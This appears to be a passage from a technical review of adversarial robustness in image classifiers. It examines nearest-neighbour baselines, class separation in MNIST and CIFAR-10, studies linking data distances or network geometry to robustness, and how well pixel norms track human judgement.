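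| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES, best-tuned | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% |

Hagai and Weiss say that they can calculate robust accuracy for 1-NN exactly, and on MNIST they report 85.4% in ℓ2 and 79.4% in ℓ∞. These figures are inconsistent. The ℓ2 budget contains every change that the ℓ∞ budget allows, so exact robust accuracy on the same images cannot be higher in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞.

A budget of 8.4 is also very large on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In the sample that Risse and colleagues measured, the ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit ranged from 3.03 to 10.18. If that distance is below 8.4, the attacker can replace the image with a training image of another class, and 1-NN is certain to fail.

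With the exact attack, Wang and colleagues fooled 1-NN on all 100 of their correctly classified test images of 0s and 8s, using changes that averaged 2.49. At most 30% of those images could therefore have needed a change of 8.4 or more, so an average robust accuracy of 85% over all 45 pairs of digits is not credible on this scale.

A different pixel scale could explain part of the discrepancy. Hagai and Weiss do not state the scale for MNIST, although they took the budget of 0.3 from TRADES, which uses it for pixels between 0 and 1. Dividing pixel values by their standard deviation, a routine step before training a network, would multiply MNIST distances by about 3.2. A budget of 8.4 would then correspond to a more reasonable 2.6 on the 0–1 scale. However, rescaling both budgets by the same factor cannot explain why the ℓ2 accuracy is higher than the ℓ∞ accuracy. At least one of the two figures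 must come from an inexact attack or from a different set of images.

The ℓ2 figures for MNIST are therefore no evidence that 1-NN is robust, and the ℓ∞ figures may also overstate its robustness. With all ten classes and a budget of 0.1, the exact attack by Wang and colleagues fooled 1-NN on 27% of MNIST images and 78% of Fashion-MNIST images. On two-class problems with a budget of 0.3, Hagai and Weiss report failures on 21% and 27% respectively. Two-class problems are easier, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

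The CIFAR-10 results pass the same check, since 1-NN does worse in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞, though they contain one small inconsistency. Hagai and Weiss report 100% robust accuracy on the training images of all 45 problems, in both norms. But the two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are only 2.83 apart in ℓ2, so the 1-NN boundary passes 1.41 from each, within the budget of 1.74. With only a few such images among 10,000, the accuracy would still round to 100%.

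### Why separation is not enough for 1-NN

The classes in these training sets are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On the two-class CIFAR-10 problems, 1-NN's accuracy under attack is 41 percentage points below perfect. Of these, 25 points come from images that it misclassifies even without an attack, because they are closer to the wrong class than to the right one. The other 16 come from images that it classifies correctly, but by too small a margin to withstand the attack. On MNIST, 1-NN misclassifies less than 1% of images without an attack, and the attack lowers its accuracy by 20 points.

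Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, trace the problem to distances within each class. They call a dataset aligned if the largest distance between any two images of the same class is smaller than the smallest distance between images of different classes. 1-NN makes no errors on aligned data, because every training image of the right class is closer to a new image than any training image of another class is. They found that no standard image dataset is close to meeting this condition.

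| Data | Norm | Closest images of different classes | Farthest images of the same class | 1-NN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.81 | 1.0 | 78.9% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 2.78 | 15.7 | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 1.0 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.84 | 51.7 | 35.5% |

All the distances are between test and training images. (The main table in the paper prints error rates in its accuracy column, such as 21.08% for MNIST in ℓ∞. The appendix has the correct accuracies.)

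Alignment is a much stronger condition than 1-NN needs. In ℓ2, the farthest pair of images of the same digit is more than five times as far apart as the closest pair of images of different digits, yet 1-NN classifies 97% of test digits correctly. It needs only one training image of the right class nearby, however far away the rest of the class is. The farthest same-class distance also doesn't distinguish between datasets in ℓ∞, because it is 1.0 for all five that Park and colleagues measured.

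Their accuracy figures are more informative, because they put a minimum on the distance from a mislabelled image to the nearest training image of its own class. When 1-NN mislabels an image, that distance is at least as large as the distance to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 1-NN mislabels 82% of test images, and every test image is at least 0.22 from the nearest training image of another class. So for at least 82% of test images, the nearest training image of their own class is also at least 0.22 away, which is seven times the usual budget of 8/255. These distances don't meet the requirement of the sampling theorem from the section on natural robustness, that every possible image be close to a training image of the right class.

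Park and colleagues show that 1-NN is inaccurate on separated data, which Yang and colleagues had also pointed out. Park and colleagues conclude, contrary to Yang and colleagues, that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict in the pixel space of real datasets. Their measurements do not support this, because another classifier may still be both accurate and robust on the same images.

### Why MNIST is misleading

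MNIST has the largest ℓ∞ separation of all the collections, so Risse and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect robustness at a budget of 0.3. They explain that turning one digit into another almost always means changing some pixel from nearly black to nearly white, or the reverse. Most pairs of images of the same digit also differ this much in some pixel. For example, moving the edge of a stroke one pixel to the left changes some pixel from black to white, so the ℓ∞ distance is close to 1 even though the digit is the same.

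The large ℓ∞ distances between different digits in MNIST result mostly from the high contrast of the images, and are little guide to how different the digits are. Switching 1-NN from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distance raises its error rate on MNIST from 3% to 21%. By the same reasoning as for CIFAR-10, at least 21% of test digits are more than 0.81 in ℓ∞ distance from every one of the roughly 6,000 training images of the same digit.

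High contrast also gives networks an easy defence that 1-NN lacks. Take a stored 3 and a stored 8 that differ in 100 pixels, each black in one image and white in the other. A new 3 agrees with the stored 3 on 65 of these pixels and with the stored 8 on 35. The other pixels have no influence on which stored image is closer. If an attacker shifts each of the 65 pixels towards the 8 by ε, 1-NN compares

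- squared distance to the 3: 35 + 65ε²
- squared distance to the 8: 65(1 − ε)²

The two are equal when ε = 30/130, or 0.23. A budget of 0.3 is therefore enough to fool 1-NN, even though the ℓ∞ distance between the stored images is 1. To withstand 0.3, the new image would have to agree with the stored 3 on at least 72 of the 100 pixels.

Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification would completely undo this attack and any other with a budget below 0.5. An adversarially trained network can learn similar thresholds, which may be why TRADES keeps 97% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. By contrast, 1-NN adds up all the small shifts when it computes distances.

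Schott and colleagues, whom Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite, tested a classifier that compares a digit with the closest image that a generative model of each class can produce. Their results indicate how much rounding pixels to black or white affects robustness. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the original classifier was 8% accurate and a version for black-and-white images was 77% accurate. Under ℓ2 attacks, which can completely reverse a few pixels, the original was 80% accurate and the black-and-white version was 39% accurate.

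Few pixels in a photograph are purely black or white, so rounding them all to black or white would destroy most of the picture. High robust accuracy on MNIST in ℓ∞ is therefore a poor predictor of the same method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### All ten classes of CIFAR-10

The two-class problems also make 1-NN look better on CIFAR-10 than it is. With all ten classes, its accuracy without any attack is only 35.5%, and its robust accuracy can't be higher. Of the four norms that Park and colleagues tried, ℓ1, the sum of the absolute pixel differences, gave the highest accuracy without an attack, 39.6%.

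Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench on all ten classes. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, 1-NN was more robust than nearly all of them. The accuracy of one network, which was robust to the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained on, fell below 5%, so 1-NN could beat it with a low score. Under ℓ∞ attacks, 1-NN beat nearly all of the networks on the training images, whose labels it stores, but not on the test images.

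In 2024, Hagai and Weiss reported that the best networks trained with extra data had a robust accuracy above 70% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One of the leading networks used 50 million generated images. The best network in Bunzel's 2026 survey reaches 75.3%, more than twice the accuracy of ℓ2 1-NN on unattacked images. Hagai and Weiss use 1-NN in pixel space as a baseline and do not recommend it for classifying images. They expect better results from nearest-neighbour methods that measure distances in other feature spaces.

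## Whether pixel distances predict the robustness of neural networks

The positions of the training images determine the robustness radius of every input for 1-NN but not for neural networks, so only experiments can show whether pixel distances predict a network's robustness. They might predict differences between datasets, so that networks trained on widely spaced classes are more robust than networks trained on closely spaced ones. They might also predict differences between images, so that an image is harder to attack if it is far from other classes or close to training images of its own class. Experiments give some support to the prediction about datasets, with clear exceptions. The prediction about images is almost untested in pixel space.

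### Comparing datasets

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in so many ways that we learn little about the effect of distance by comparing them. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, instead changed the pixel values of each dataset while keeping the pictures recognisable. They trained new networks on each version and attacked those networks on test images from the same version.

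To smooth the MNIST images, they blurred each digit by averaging over a small square window, then kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at each pixel. The strokes stay bright, but their edges fade into the background. They also made a version with every pixel rounded to black or white.

For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

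Pixel values don't change at p = 2. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4, 0.83 at p = 8 and 1 when p is infinite. Values of p below 2 move pixels towards mid-grey.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 83.1% |
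| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded | 80.3% | 79.7% |

The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. From p = 1 to p = 8, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, while robust accuracy more than doubled. These robust accuracies come from attacks, so they are upper bounds, but rounding had the same effect under a method that guarantees a limit on robust error. That limit was 37.7% for the original MNIST and 3.0% for the rounded version.

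To see whether distance explains the differences, Ding and colleagues computed an inter-class distance for each version. For each image, they averaged the ℓ2 distances to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes. For each class, they then averaged the lowest tenth of these averages. Unlike the smallest distance between classes, this measure barely changes when a few labels are wrong. They used ℓ2 even though the attacks were in ℓ∞, because the ℓ∞ distance between almost any two images is close to 1.

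The reported correlation between inter-class distance and robust accuracy is strong and positive. On CIFAR-10, the distance rises with every increase in saturation. On MNIST, it is about 8.7 for the rounded digits, 7.3 for the originals and 6.9 after 5 × 5 smoothing. The only exception is 2 × 2 smoothing, which raises the distance slightly but lowers robust accuracy from 95.1% to 93.0%.

Saturation also leaves the attacker less room to change the image, because a black pixel cannot get darker. Ding and colleagues ruled this out as the cause by letting the attack use pixel values below 0 and above 1. At p = 4, robust accuracy was 64.0% whether or not the attack had to stay between 0 and 1.

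### Equal distances with different robustness

The correlation does not show that distance makes the networks robust, since smoothing and saturation change other things too. Ding and colleagues therefore compared versions of MNIST with equal inter-class distances. They reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits to match the distances in the smoothed version, since reducing the contrast of every image by the same factor shrinks all distances by that factor.

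| Inter-class distance | Smoothed digits | Original digits, lower contrast | Rounded digits, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

At an inter-class distance of 6.85, the network misclassifies 10.4% of the smoothed digits, either before or after an attack, but only 1.5% of the rounded ones. Inter-class distance alone therefore cannot predict robust accuracy, even when the ten digits, training method and budget are the same.

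Ding and colleagues leave the cause open, but it may be that a network can learn to threshold pixels in high-contrast images. Thresholding still works on the rounded digits with the lowest contrast, where every pixel is about 0.1 or 0.9 and a change of 0.3 cannot move it past 0.5. The smoothed digits have grey pixels along every stroke, and the attacker can push many of these across any threshold. An ℓ2 distance combines all the pixel differences into one number, which doesn't show whether they are large or small.

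Distance also doesn't measure how many inputs lie near the boundary, as a theoretical example from the same paper shows. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a cube with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by 8/255. If the label depends on whether the first coordinate is above one half, the attacker can fool the perfect classifier on 6% of inputs. If the label instead depends on whether the sum of all coordinates is above its average, the attacker can shift the sum by 96, which is six times its standard deviation of 16, so nearly every input is vulnerable. The classes touch in both cases, so the smallest distance between them is zero.

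CIFAR-10 with random labels is another counterexample. Its classes are on average almost as far apart as the original classes, but no network could predict the labels of new images.

Robustness also depends on the network. Ding and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different widths on the original CIFAR-10, so the distances between classes were the same for all of them. Robust accuracy on the training images was 32% for the narrowest network and 90% for the widest. On the test images it was 35% and 43%.

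Other properties of the data may also affect robustness. Xiong and colleagues survey work linking robustness to density, meaning how close together the images of a class are. In one study they describe, networks were still more robust on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 after the digits had been enlarged to the same number of pixels. Another proves that if two normally distributed classes have very different spreads, even the most accurate classifier can be fragile. Xiong and colleagues point out that most studies examine one property at a time, although the properties are hard to change separately. Saturation, for example, both increases distances and removes grey pixels.

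Pixel distance can therefore help to compare versions of one dataset that differ in a known way, but it is a poor basis for ranking unrelated datasets by robustness. The difficulty of classifying unattacked images is also a poor guide. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures in Fashion-MNIST to outlines, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

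### Comparing images

The best-known evidence about single images comes from *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They studied whether attacks on adversarially trained networks succeed more often on test images that are far from the training data. (They are not the Zhang, Peng and Yang who proved the 2026 theorems on nonparametric classification.)

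They measured distance in feature space. For each test image, they averaged the ℓ2 distances between the network's internal activations for that image and for its five nearest training images. They rejected pixel distance because they think it does not reflect how far apart images really are, but they report no test of it.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often on images further from the training data. The trend was similar when the features came from an ordinary network instead of an adversarially trained one. Zhang and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, so the trend is not just due to distant images being misclassified before the attack. However, they measured the distance to training images of any class, so the result doesn't directly show whether own-class distance, other-class distance or the margin predicts robustness.

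They call regions with few training images "blind spots" and looked for a simple way to produce images in them. On a pixel scale from −0.5 to 0.5, they replaced every pixel value x with αx + β, which lowers the contrast and can add a grey background. The adversarially trained MNIST network still classified about 98% of the altered digits correctly. But attacks succeeded far more often on these digits than on the originals, even when the maximum perturbation was reduced in proportion to the contrast.

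The table gives their results on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where a black background becomes dark grey. The fourth column adds the new background level to the attacker's budget.

| α and β | Background level | Budget | Highest level the attacker can give the background | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
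| 0.8 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.8 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The success rate rises steadily with the fourth column. The results for an unreduced budget of 0.3 fit this trend, and those for Fashion-MNIST follow it almost perfectly. This suggests a simpler explanation than blind spots. The network learned to tolerate black pixels raised by up to 0.3, and it fails soon after the brightening and the attack together exceed that limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack goes beyond the changes the network was trained to resist.

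Feature distance, by contrast, did not reveal the problem. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, the distances from the digits to the training data barely changed, yet the attack success rate rose from 10% to 82%. The success rate depended on how far the attacked pixels were from the values covered in training. Low contrast itself does little harm to a network trained on it, since Ding and colleagues' networks kept a robust accuracy of about 95% on original digits with slightly reduced contrast and over 98% on rounded digits with a factor of 0.79.

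No later study appears to have directly compared each image's own-class pixel distance, other-class pixel distance or margin with the smallest change that fools a network. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which predicts the classes an attack is likely to confuse, also uses distances in feature space.

A positive margin is not necessary for a network to be robust, as figures for CIFAR-10 show. Only 35.5% of test images are closer in ℓ2 to a training image of their own class than to one of any other class, since 1-NN has an accuracy of 35.5%. The best network in Bunzel's survey classifies 75.3% of test images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. At least 39% of test images are therefore classified correctly under attack even though their nearest training image in pixel space is of the wrong class. The margin might still help to predict which images fail,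 but nobody seems to have checked.

### Why the boundary can be close when the classes are far apart

Ordinary training adjusts a network until it gives the right labels with high confidence, but it does not require the decision boundary to be midway between the classes. The existence theorem shows only that a well-placed boundary is possible.

Training images can be much further from each other than from a classifier's boundary. Suppose that a training set has 300 images in 3,072 dimensions, half in each of two classes, and that pixel values can be negative. Each image is 55 from the origin and at right angles to all the others, so any two are 78 apart. The flat boundary that separates the classes with the widest margin is still only √(3,072/300) = 3.2 from each image. An attacker can combine small steps towards all 150 images of the other class and away from all 150 of the image's own class.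 Each step brings the image closer to the boundary, and their effects add up.

A network with one internal unit per training image can have a robustness radius almost nine times as large on the same data. Each unit is active only near its own image and counts toward that image's class, so a change shorter than about 28 cannot switch off the right unit or switch on a wrong one.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that ordinary training leads to the fragile kind of solution in settings like this one. They consider networks with one layer of ReLU units. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Once training has fitted every label, it pushes the weights towards a solution of this problem:

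make the sum of the squared weights as small as possible, while the output for every training image is at least 1 in the right direction

In practice, training may reach only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the weights while classifying every training image with a fixed output margin. For a linear classifier, small weights mean a distant boundary, so solving this problem also maximises the distance from the boundary to the data, but this is no longer true for a ReLU network. Vardi and colleagues show that if the images are nearly at right angles, a change of order √(d/m) fools the trained network on every training image, however wide the network is, where d is the number of dimensions and m the number of images. The same change works for all images of one class, and its reverse works for the other.

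Their proof requires fewer training images than dimensions, unless only a few of the images have an output of exactly 1. In experiments, the same change also fooled networks trained on much larger sets.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new images and larger training sets. The data form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Ordinary training gives an accurate network, but a change of order √(d/k) fools it on nearly all new examples, as long as both classes have a fair share of the clusters. Fooling a robust network for the same data would require a change of at least √d/8.

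They also compare the trained network with 1-NN. Both classify new examples correctly if the clusters are tight. Fooling 1-NN takes a change of order √d, comparable to the distance between clusters, while a much smaller change fools the network when there are many clusters. An image's distances to training images of its own class and of other classes are the same for both classifiers, so these distances cannot predict the network's robustness without some knowledge of how it was trained.

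These theorems concern networks with a single hidden layer, trained in idealised small steps on artificial data. They disprove the general claim that ordinary training produces a robust network whenever the classes are widely separated, but they don't establish that the same mechanism explains the fragility of deep networks on photographs.

### Predictors that depend on the network

Networks trained on the same images can differ greatly in robustness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. They suggest that a network is fragile when the set of inputs it confidently assigns to a class has too many dimensions. For the class "cat", this set could be every possible input that the network classifies as a cat with a probability above 0.9, even if the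 input looks like static.

To sample the set, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, stopping at 0.9. They measured the dimension of the samples mainly with the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 3.

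| Set of images | Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | – | About 10 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | 0% | About 3,060 |
| Samples from a moderately robust network | 43% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Samples from the most robust networks | Over 70% | About 250 on average |

Salvatore and colleagues report a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy, but they show it only in plots, without a coefficient. They found the same trend on ImageNet, where the samples from an ordinary network filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. For the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimension looked like horses, dogs or deer, but nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

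A simple model shows why the dimension might matter. The expected squared distance between two random points in the unit cube is 1/6 per coordinate. If a class set extends far in d of the D directions, only the remaining D − d contribute, so the expected squared distance from a random point to the set is about (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10 this is about 500 when d is small and close to zero when the set fills the space. The measured squared distances from noise to the class sets followed this pattern, falling from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs were slightly smaller and strongly correlated with the distances from noise.

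However, the participation ratio may mostly reflect how far the search moved from its starting point. An ordinary network reaches a probability of 0.9 after a tiny change, so its samples remain almost pure noise. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples, and a million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's. Robust networks need larger changes, which give the samples more of a common pattern and lower the ratio. The correlation may then mean only that networks that resist small changes to photographs also resist small changes to noise.

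The threshold of 0.9 adds to the difference. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 60–70% to test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The search therefore has to reach a confidence that is unusually high for robust networks but not for ordinary ones.

The comparison with photographs is also uneven. People still see a cat when faint noise is added to a photograph of one, and the noise can vary in all 3,072 directions in pixel space. So the set of images that people would call cats has as many dimensions as pixel space, even though collected photographs vary mainly in a few.

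Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks' internal activations instead. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, three normally and the rest each against one of three single-step attacks. They measured how far an attack moved a digit in a three-dimensional map of the network's activations, relative to the typical distance between digits in that map. They also counted how often the original digit remained among the ten nearest neighbours of its altered version.

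They conclude that these measures can rank defences in the opposite order to robust accuracy. The networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under that attack. But averaged over all three attacks, their activations moved further than those of the other defended networks. At the largest budget, the original digit was among the ten nearest neighbours only 30% of the time.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from comparing attacks of different strengths. The ℓ∞ attack changes one pixel by the full budget and the others by less, while another of the attacks, FGSM, changes every pixel by the full budget. At the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 23.2 under FGSM. When all the networks face FGSM at the largest budget, the two kinds of measure agree on the order:

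| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Relative movement of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Against the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Against FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues recommend reporting geometry alongside accuracy. How far an image moves within a network shows how strongly the network reacts to an attack, but the image can move a long way without crossing the decision boundary, or cross it after a short move.

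In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) change the internal distances directly. They train a network one layer at a time and keep the ratio of between-class to within-class distances in each layer near a chosen value slightly above 1. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the resulting networks lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise than an ordinary network did. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation among existing networks, because the researchers set the distances themselves. But FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger attack might find adversarial examples that FGSM missed.

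## Whether pixel distance measures the right kind of similarity

All the guarantees and tests so far use a norm to define which changes to an image count as small. Different classifiers do better under different norms, and none of these norms matches human judgement closely.

### Boundaries that suit one norm but not another

In the earlier example of two classes on concentric spheres, the best decision boundary for ℓ∞ comes very close to the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for spheres of radius r₁ and r₂ in n dimensions.

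To find a point on the best ℓ∞ boundary, they start at the top of the inner sphere, (0, …, 0, r₁). An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so they rest a cube of half-width Δ on this point and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then Δ away from both classes in ℓ∞, so it lies on the boundary. An upper corner has coordinates (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ), and because it lies on the outer sphere,

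(n − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²

As n grows, Δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The centre of the cube is directly above the top of the inner sphere, so Δ is also the ℓ2 distance between them. With radii of 1 and 3, the best ℓ2 boundary is always 1 away from the inner sphere, while the best ℓ∞ boundary comes much closer:

| Dimensions | ℓ2 distance from the top of the inner sphere to the best ℓ∞ boundary |
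|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.26 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.10 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.05 |

In an experiment on such spheres, networks trained to be robust in ℓ∞ became more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks as the number of dimensions rose.

The theorem describes the worst case, a point whose whole length is in a single coordinate. If the length is spread evenly over 100 of the 3,072 coordinates, the distance straight outwards to the ℓ∞ boundary is 0.43, and for a point in a random direction from the centre it is about 0.87. The conflict between the norms is therefore severe at a few points on the spheres and mild at most others.

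On real images, even the size of the budget can change which classifier looks best. Risse and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found these robust accuracies in ℓ∞:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with a penalty for small margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
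| Penalty for small margins in ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at the smallest budget and the worst at the largest. Changing the norm can also reverse the order of two networks. But the norms do not always conflict. With the third method, training for ℓ∞ gave better robustness in both norms than training for ℓ2. A robustness score therefore ranks classifiers only for the norm and budget used to measure it.

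### Large distances between similar pictures

Pixel distance compares each pixel only with the one in the same position, so moving a digit can produce a larger distance than turning it into another digit. Suppose a 1 is a white bar on a black background, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide. Moving the bar 2 pixels to the right changes 80 pixels, because 40 turn black and 40 turn white. Turning the 1 into a 7 by adding a bar 2 pixels tall and 8 wide to the left of its top changes only 16.

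| Change to the 1 | Pixels reversed | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Move it sideways by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 |
| Move it sideways by two pixels | 80 | 8.9 |
| Add a bar 7 pixels long and 2 thick at the top, making a 7 | 14 | 3.7 |

The ℓ∞ distance is 1 in all three cases. These ℓ2 distances are realistic, since the nearest image of a different digit was between 3.03 and 10.18 away in the MNIST sample that Risse and colleagues measured.

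Simard, Le Cun and Denker (1992), in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, show a handwritten 9 that is closer in ℓ2 to a 4 than to another 9, because the two 9s differ in slant and thickness. They propose tangent distance as a remedy. For each image, they calculate how the pixels change under a slight shift, rotation, rescaling, distortion or thickening of the strokes. Adding mixtures of these changes to the image gives approximate variants of it, which together form a flat surface. The tangent distance between two images is the shortest distance between their surfaces.

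On 16 × 16 images of digits from US mail, tangent distance reduced the error rate of 1-NN from 5.9% to 2.6%, close to the human error rate of 2.5%. More than half of the errors therefore came from the distance rather than the nearest-neighbour rule. However, better accuracy does not guarantee better robustness, because tangent distance is never larger than ℓ2 distance and so also brings images of other classes closer.

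Photographs have the same problem. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) discusses CIFAR-10 images of a dog and a horse that a network misclassified as a cat and a truck after a slight shift and rotation. The altered images were at least 15.83 from the originals in ℓ2 distance and 0.87 in ℓ∞ distance, while the closest images of different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample were only 3.61 and 0.27 apart.

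The usual pixel budgets exclude rotations and shifts of an image. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks are still vulnerable to them. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) looks for these failures by searching over angles and shifts instead of pixel values.

### Small distances between different pictures

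Sharif and colleagues also tested the reverse, asking 399 people to label images that were close to an original in pixel distance. Some had changes meant to fool only a network, while others had changes of about the same size meant to fool people as well. To make the second kind, a researcher edited MNIST digits by hand, and an algorithm searched for changes to CIFAR-10 images that reduced structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look.

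| Data and size of change | People's accuracy, originals | Changes meant to fool only a network | Changes meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

If a change to an image alters what people see in it, a classifier should change its answer too. An invariance attack is a change of this kind that leaves the classifier's answer the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) made such attacks on MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and the same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

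Their algorithm takes a test digit and looks for a similar training digit with a different label. It tries each candidate with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, and some shearing and resizing, and picks the version closest to the test digit. For an ℓ∞ attack, it then moves the value of every pixel in the test digit towards that version by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

Another version of the attack limits the number of changed pixels instead. It groups the pixels that differ strongly into regions, tries every combination of regions, and uses a generative model to choose the most convincing result. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the pixel limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

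| Limit on the change | Method | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | Algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% probably include every image whose most common label changed. Jacobsen and colleagues also report 48 and 14 images out of 100 under a stricter rule, which requires at least 70% of people to agree on the new label. Tramèr and colleagues say the 55% uses the stricter rule, but their counts would then add up to 107 images out of 100.

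Tramèr and colleagues checked how often classifiers agreed with people on the images with a new label. Two of the classifiers, both from Schott and colleagues, compare a digit with the output of generative models.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3, by original labels | Agreement with people, changes of 0.3 | Agreement with people, changes of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 51% |
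| Generative models | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Generative models, black-and-white images | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| Network adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |

The black-and-white classifier shows how high robustness can cause these errors. Rounding erases every stroke fainter than 0.5, so if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes fainter than that, the classifier still receives the original 1.

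The agreement figures come from only about 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. They also depend on which ordinary network is the baseline, since the ordinary network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images. Better evidence comes from networks of the same design that were adversarially trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits.

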